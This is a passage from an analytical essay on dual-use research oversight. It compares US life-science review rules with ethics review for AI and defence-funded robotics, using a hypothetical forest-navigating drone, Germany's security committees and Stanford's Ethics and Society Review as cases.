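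The people who run these reviews have complained mostly about unclear rules. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists. The participants supported the aims of the 2024 policy but found it vague, and they had no practical guidance from the agencies and no money for the extra work. One said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this". Others feared that two universities would read the same rule differently, or that risky research would move to places without federal funding, where the policy did not apply. The organisers invited the participants and the policy had not yet taken effect, so the workshop is better evidence of where the text was confusing than of how review works in practice.

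The government has kept several features that critics objected to. The 2026 policy again gives universities new duties without new money, and it still relies on terms that experts can interpret differently. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what it costs to comply with this policy or the earlier ones.

Supporters of tighter control are not satisfied either. Lipsitch said the new policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. One gap is private research. A university with federal life-science funding must report its privately funded risky projects each year, but the government can't stop such projects at a company that takes no federal money. Changing that would need a new law, according to the policy. Some critics also doubt that any risk plan is enough. Gillum and colleagues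 cite the scholar Evans, who argues that no precaution can fully allow for human error in a high-security laboratory and that certain experiments are therefore indefensible. On that view, those experiments should be banned, and the remaining problem is to define them narrowly enough.

Gronvall, who had welcomed the 2024 rules, thinks the 2026 policy is meant to chill all research on infectious disease. She also told *Science* that scientists often can't predict what an experiment will do, which is why they do it. This is a serious problem for a system in which scientists must first write down a prediction and can be punished if it is false. The government has partly allowed for this by counting a result as a "potential" outcome only if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". But a scientist who misses an unexpected result and fails to report it can still lose funding.

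In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, states that the policy is not meant to stop scientists from doing or publishing basic or applied research. ASM (2026) supports strong oversight but says the prohibited categories are so broad that shutting down the research they cover would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Better facilities would reduce accidents but would not prevent the misuse of published results, which was the Fink committee's main concern.

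## Whether that review could work for autonomy research

Several scholars have proposed extending dual-use review from the life sciences to AI, but they would copy different parts of it. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) take the list of seven effects that make life-science research "of concern" and rewrite it to fit large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The question of whether an experiment could make a vaccine ineffective becomes whether language models are outpacing countermeasures such as fact-checking software. They also replace the effect of letting a germ infect new species with falling costs, which let more people misuse a model.

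Grinbaum and Adomaitis concluded that research on large language models counts as dual-use research of concern (DURC), though they did not want to stop it. That label would cover nearly the whole field, because almost any capable language model can easily write persuasive lies. Most biology experiments produce none of the seven effects on the DURC list, so in biology the list picks out only a few for closer attention. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also left out most of the DURC review procedure. They recommended testing models for abuse, using better training data and adding hidden watermarks to text, but no committee would examine a project before it began. They used "dual use" in the life-science sense and set military use aside.

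In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* (2025), Brenneis, a philosopher in Darmstadt, proposes copying more of the procedure. AI researchers would assess risks early, work through checklists and register their plans in advance. Research ethics committees like those in medicine would then consider how others might misuse the results. Krauel and Frewer (2024), in *Dual use concerns in artificial intelligence and the neurosciences*, suggested a new intergovernmental agency to monitor research in every field. In robotics, that agency would answer to the same governments that pay for military drones.

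Nobody appears to have published a detailed version of such a review for robotics in 2025 or 2026. In Germany, where committees already review research in all subjects, the committees' national coordinators have at least considered it. Slides by Lengauer (2022), who co-chairs the coordinating body, list research on industrial robots that could lead to war drones as an example of a security risk.

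### A drone that flies through forests

Suppose a lab at an American university wants to build a small quadcopter that flies through dense forest at 10 metres per second. It would use only cameras and motion sensors, with no GPS, laser scanner or radio link. The Army Research Office would pay $1.5 million over three years, and the lab would publish a paper, the code and the trained neural network that steers the drone. This hypothetical project resembles the fast indoor flight research DARPA funded.

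Foresters could use the drone to survey trees, and rescuers could use it to look for lost hikers. Soldiers could use it to find enemies hidden under the trees, and an armed version could attack them even if they jammed radio signals.

The life-science procedure starts by identifying the projects that need review. This was easy under the 2014 policy, because a project either involved one of 15 listed germs or did not. No part of the drone could identify it in the same way, since delivery robots and toys also have cameras, small computers and neural networks. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on dual use in language research, sets out the argument that regulators should forbid misuse instead of whole directions of research, because machine learning is too general for such bans.

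The lack of a list is less serious than it looks, because the US government dropped its own list of germs in 2026 and now asks about effects and consequences. Several of those effects also apply to drones, so a committee could ask whether a project helps a machine resist countermeasures, avoid detection, reach new places or spread more easily. The forest drone meets all four criteria because it resists jamming, hides below the treetops, flies where other drones crash and runs on cheap hardware. But a drone that inspects the underside of bridges might meet most of them too.

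The questions therefore need a threshold, such as a large improvement on software that anyone can already download. A funding call that names a combat use could also trigger review, and a university can check for this in minutes, though sponsors might respond by writing vaguer calls. Hähnel's *Conceptualizing dual use* proposes classifying dual-use risks along three dimensions, which might help a committee rank projects that a yes-or-no list would handle badly.

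American universities already have committees that protect people who take part in experiments, but under federal rules they should not consider the long-term effects of applying the results. Stanford Ethics and Society Review's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, a guide for applicants to Stanford's AI grants, gives this as a reason for having a separate review.

Five biologists can judge most biology projects, but five roboticists might know little about how armies use drones, even if they could say whether the forest drone was new. Some would probably also have the same sponsor. The committee would also need a specialist in the law of war, someone who had operated military drones, and a forester or rescuer. Few universities have all these people, but universities could share them. In Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that ended in 2020, at least two outside experts carried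 out each full ethics screening, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*.

### Weighing small steps

Reviewers of a virus experiment can picture one altered virus starting an epidemic. Robotics usually advances in smaller steps. The forest project might raise the best published speed from seven metres per second to ten, and no single paper would make an attack drone possible. A committee could approve twenty such projects, each for good reasons, without ever considering their combined effect. It could avoid this by reviewing several years of a lab's plans at once, along with the sponsor's related projects.

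The committee could also ask, as Shevlane and Dafoe do, what particular people could do with the results that they can't do now. For both the forest drone and fast indoor flight, the main worry would be that a small armed group could get working code.

Examining the benefits in the same detail would help too. A forester might be content with a slower drone that carries a laser scanner. Rescuers might want a radio link so that they know as soon as the drone finds the hiker, although radio often works badly under trees. If civil users don't need the features that make the drone useful in combat, the civil benefits are a weaker reason for including them.

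### Mitigation, code and sanctions

A mitigation plan works well in biology when scientists can change an experiment so that it never produces the dangerous organism. Under the 2026 US policy, a plan can also limit who enters the laboratory and require scientists to tell journals about a risk before submitting a paper, according to CITI Program, which trains research staff in compliance. The forest lab could leave people out of its training images, fly its quadcopters without a payload and refuse to test on the Army's terrain. Anyone with the code and a commercial quadcopter could undo the first two measures without a high-security laboratory.

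Because copying is cheap, controlling access to the lab is nearly useless, but the plan can still limit what the university itself does. If the lab never trains the drone to recognise people, the Army has to find someone else to do it. Some standard safeguards would backfire. Stanford's guide suggests running sensing software on the user's own device so that nobody else can collect the data, but running all the software on board makes the forest drone hard to jam.

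Advice on publication could work better in robotics than it did for the bird-flu papers, because a lab can release the paper, the code, the trained network and the flight data separately. It could publish the paper and give the network only to people who signed an agreement on its use. The university would then have to ask its lawyers whether the withheld software still counted as fundamental research, since that depends on whether the lab intends to publish it.

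The committee has to give this advice early. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 446 rejected or withdrawn ICLR submissions that reviewers had flagged for an ethical concern and that the authors later made public in a new version. In 217, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed the wording. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 (17%).

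Nishi and colleagues had no comparison group of papers without flags and could not count projects that authors had abandoned because of a flag. But their explanation is plausible. By the time reviewers see a paper, the authors have usually collected the data and run the experiments, so rewriting a paragraph takes much less work than changing the research.

The last part of the procedure is the sanction. In biology, the government can withdraw funding from scientists who break the rules. DoD could attach similar conditions to robotics grants. A university doesn't have to wait for this, because it is the legal party to the award and can refuse to submit or sign a proposal until the review is complete.

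Neither measure would affect a company that built the forest drone with its own money. Grinbaum and Adomaitis raised this objection about language models, whose developers rarely depend on government grants. The objection is weaker for academic robotics, where DoD pays for much of the work. The life-science rules also don't cover most private research. Companies sometimes adopt reviews voluntarily, and Stanford (2023) reported that several large technology companies were using its review as a model. A maker of armed drones would have little reason to adopt one, and a professor who disliked the rules could move the project to a spin-off.

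### When the sponsor wants the military use

The hardest problem is that biology reviewers can rely on a treaty that bans biological weapons, while a robotics committee would often face a sponsor that wants a military use. The Army would pay for the forest drone because it wants to find people under trees. If a committee member wrote "soldiers could use this to find and attack people hiding in a forest", the committee would have to decide whether that was a risk or a benefit.

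Stanford's guide describes dual use as "co-opted for nefarious purposes or by motivated actors", and the official US definition of DURC covers research that someone could misapply. Read literally, neither definition covers an army using a drone it paid for, because the army hasn't co-opted or misapplied it. A committee could therefore approve the forest drone without discussing what its sponsor wants it for.

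A university could accept this limit and review only misuse by others. The Army would probably cooperate, because it doesn't want armed groups or rival armies to have the drone either. The committee could then do useful work on the release of code. But the Army might prefer that the lab give the software to the Army and nobody else. That would reduce what the Army considers misuse, but it would also turn an open project into a private service for one army. The university could then announce that the project had passed an ethics review, although the committee had never considered the main ethical objection to it.

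If the committee is also to judge the intended use, it needs a standard. Biologists have a treaty against biological weapons, but no treaty bans autonomous weapons in general, and five professors won't settle whether the US Army does more good than harm. The university could instead adopt a rule beforehand, for example that it will not help to develop weapons that choose human targets by themselves. The committee would then decide only whether a project breaks the rule. People would still disagree about the rule, but they could argue about it once, in public, instead of with every grant.

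The forest drone would probably pass under that rule, because it only navigates. But after two years the Army might offer to renew the grant if the drone learns to recognise people and fly towards them. The lab might accept, because it has students to pay and the new work uses the same software. Kuipers described colleagues who accepted a series of such changes, each of them small. Under the biology procedure, a committee must check a funded project at least once a year and scientists must report changes. This repeated review is probably the most useful part of the procedure for defence-funded robotics, because at every renewal somebody outside the lab would compare the new aims with the old ones.

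The committee would often not know what the sponsor plans. The Army might not know yet, or might classify its plans. Reviewers would have to rely on the funding call, the contract and what the programme manager was willing to tell them. They could treat a refusal to answer as a reason to advise against the project, but this would also penalise sponsors who don't know.

Exemptions might also weaken the review. Under the life-science policy, projects that matter to national security can get a faster answer. That exception is narrow in biology, where most research has a civil purpose, but DoD could claim it for almost everything it funds.

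Professors who want to do military work worry instead that opponents of the armed forces would join the committee to block them. Ruina raised a similar concern about academic freedom during the SDI boycott. One answer is to make the committee's advice non-binding but require the official who signs the grant to read it and reply in writing. The official could still ignore good advice, but overruling a written warning is harder to defend later than never having asked for one.

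In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, bioethicist Williams-Jones (2026) criticises ethical debates for focusing on researchers' intentions, when harm also arises as other people reuse their work. This is a good reason not to approve the forest drone just because the professor sincerely wants to find lost hikers. The Army's intentions as sponsor are more informative, since it has the money and vehicles to act on them.

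The same problem could soon reach European committees. *Making the most of EU research and innovation investments*, a report that recommends "dual use by design" for the EU's next research programme, also calls for ethics and safety committees in research institutions. If the EU adopted both, these committees would review projects whose funder had asked for a military use from the start, so they would need a rule about which military uses are acceptable.

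### Germany's committees

German universities and research institutes already have committees that review security risks in any subject. The German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main public research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, recommended them in 2014. *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024) counts at least 122 committees or similar bodies, which advise more than 300 institutions. The DFG asks applicants to check their own projects and, if they see a direct risk of serious misuse, to explain how they would reduce it.

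The committees discussed at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, or about one per committee, although the surveys missed some committees. They gave entirely negative advice on nine. For 2022 and 2023, contact people from about half of the institutions replied and reported 30 cases from 11 committees. Seven of these cases were in biology, six in engineering and two in computer science, and the rest had no stated subject. The committees approved at least seven projects without conditions and eleven with conditions, and advised against two completely. Most of the remaining cases had no clear result or drew partial objections.

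Both of the completely negative decisions in those two years concerned a military partner. One committee rejected an energy project because it was clearly a collaboration on arms, and another objected to Chinese partners known to work with China's armed forces. In a third case, the committee referred an engineering project to the institution's board and a federal ministry because the sponsor's terms made it look like contract research. These cases are the best evidence that a committee modelled partly on biology review can also judge a sponsor.

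The German committees can do this because they have a broader remit than American biology committees. The DFG and the Leopoldina recommend that they ask what the sponsor is trying to achieve, whether the results are new, and whether the project should be reviewed again later. They also recommend asking what harm might follow from *not* doing the research, including in a war. The national body declined to set "red lines", so each institution applies its own principles. At Darmstadt and Göttingen, for example, committees consider whether a project fits the university's civil clause.

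The committees only advise, and the researcher makes the final decision. The figures count the committees' recommendations, not what researchers did afterwards. Many researchers may not know the committees exist, since the contact people rated their visibility within their institutions at below 50% on average. Reviews took one week to three months, and members told the national body that complex subjects stretched them to their limits. Heinrichs, Ergin Aslan and colleagues have since written guidance for the committees, *Guideline on dual use and misuse of research*.

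Governments may also divert the committees' attention to foreign partners. Officials and research organisations increasingly want someone to assess cooperation with China, and the committees are often the only body available. In December 2025 the federal and state governments and research organisations agreed on the outline of a national platform for research security, according to the University of Jena's *Establishment of a national platform for research safety*. If the platform takes over these cases, the committees will have more time for questions about weapons and misuse.

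### Stanford's review

Stanford University has the best-documented review designed for AI. Its AI institute, Stanford HAI, awards grants from its own funds and has required an Ethics and Society Review since 2020. Applicants add a statement of about a page naming each risk, a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and what they will do in their own project. After the institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund, at least two panel members from different disciplines read each one. Researchers get no money until the panel has finished. Stanford CASBS, a centre for behavioural science at the university, says that tying the review to funding reaches researchers while they can still change their plans, and includes those who wouldn't have volunteered.

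Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, reported on the panel's first year, when it reviewed six large proposals and 35 small ones. The panel asked for a further response on all the large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. Researchers mentioned dual use in ten of the small proposals, and panel members raised it in eight.

One of the small projects resembled the forest drone. The researchers wanted to interpret satellite-style images for environmental purposes, and warned that military and intelligence agencies in authoritarian states might use the models for surveillance. They argued that such states already had the resources to collect the training data, and promised to work only on sustainability. Panel members replied that naming the danger did not prevent it, and suggested collecting evidence on existing surveillance, but let the project proceed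 without a further answer. The forest lab could likewise promise to study only search and rescue, but that would have as little effect on what others did with the published code.

Twenty-three of the 35 lead researchers on the small grants answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. In interviews, though, only four of 16 could name something they had changed, although six others expected the review to affect their work later. One changed the main research question to put privacy first. Another said the review came too late because the project had already collected its data.

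Bernstein and colleagues had helped design the review they were evaluating. They acknowledged that they had not measured researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that some people had applied because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The evidence therefore shows that researchers will tolerate the process and that it changes some projects, but it does not show how many.

By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million in research funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for about 25 awards of up to $75,000, still requires the statement and includes the panel's recommendation among its selection criteria.

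Such a review would come under more pressure if it covered defence grants. Stanford HAI wants the review and can give the money to another project, whereas a university that turns down the Army loses the grant. If the HAI panel and the researchers can't agree, the institute's leaders decide. For an Army grant, the vice-president for research would usually decide, and that person is also responsible for bringing in research money.

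### Computing and AI in the 2026 life-science policy

The July 2026 life-science policy exempts purely computational work unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a germ designed by software, if the result would be dangerous enough, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*.

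This boundary is reasonable in biology, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone and making the germ takes skill and materials. A month before the policy came out, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter asking Congress to require checks at the same step, on orders for synthetic DNA. Drones have no comparably difficult step between design and use. The forest lab could train its network entirely in simulation, then install it on a commercial quadcopter in an afternoon. If review began only when software went onto a vehicle, most of the research would already be done. Weapons are usually added at a company, so a review that began at that step would usually take place outside the university.

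The exception for foreign entities would also produce odd results in robotics. A co-author at a listed Chinese university could bring the forest project under the rules, while the Army's own plans for the drone would not. That would fit DoD's recent audits of foreign partnerships but would not address concerns about how the American armed forces use the research.

The policy also makes compulsory federal review of robotics look unlikely soon. Officials chose only to monitor AI in biology, even though they already accept that some biology research is too dangerous to fund. They have less reason to restrict drone software that DoD is paying for. Universities could set up their own review sooner, individually or in groups.

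### A trial of review for autonomy projects

Several universities could jointly test whether review changes autonomy projects. Whenever a defence agency told one of their robotics labs that it intended to fund a proposal, the organisers would randomly assign the project to one of two groups. For projects in the first group, the lab would write a one-page statement and meet a committee before the university signed the grant, and again at each renewal. Projects in the second would go through only the usual legal checks. The agency wouldn't have to take part, but it would have to accept a delay of a few weeks.

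The organisers would decide in advance what counts as a change. They could use the categories that Nishi and colleagues applied to flagged papers: no relevant change, a change of wording, or a change in procedures or methods. They would need to add outcomes that matter for drones, such as whether the lab released its trained network, added person recognition or turned down an extension. Raters who didn't know which group a lab was in would then compare its original proposal with its later papers, code and renewal applications. The organisers would also have to follow abandoned projects, which Nishi and colleagues could not do.

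If 15% of labs make a real change without review and 35% do so with it, the trial would need about 150 projects to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If review raised the share only to 25%, it would need about 500. One university couldn't supply that many, since Stanford took more than four years to review 160 proposals from all subjects. Professors in the two groups would also talk to each other, which would probably make the effect look smaller than it is.

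The type of changes labs made would matter as much as the number. If reviewed labs released less code but accepted the same military extensions, the committees would reduce misuse by outsiders without affecting what the sponsor gets. If the labs turned down more extensions, review would help professors resist the gradual change that Kuipers described. The organisers should also record how long each review took and how many grants the universities lost. The trial would have to run for at least one full grant and its renewal, about four years, because a sponsor is most likely to ask a navigation lab for something closer to a weapon when the first grant runs out.
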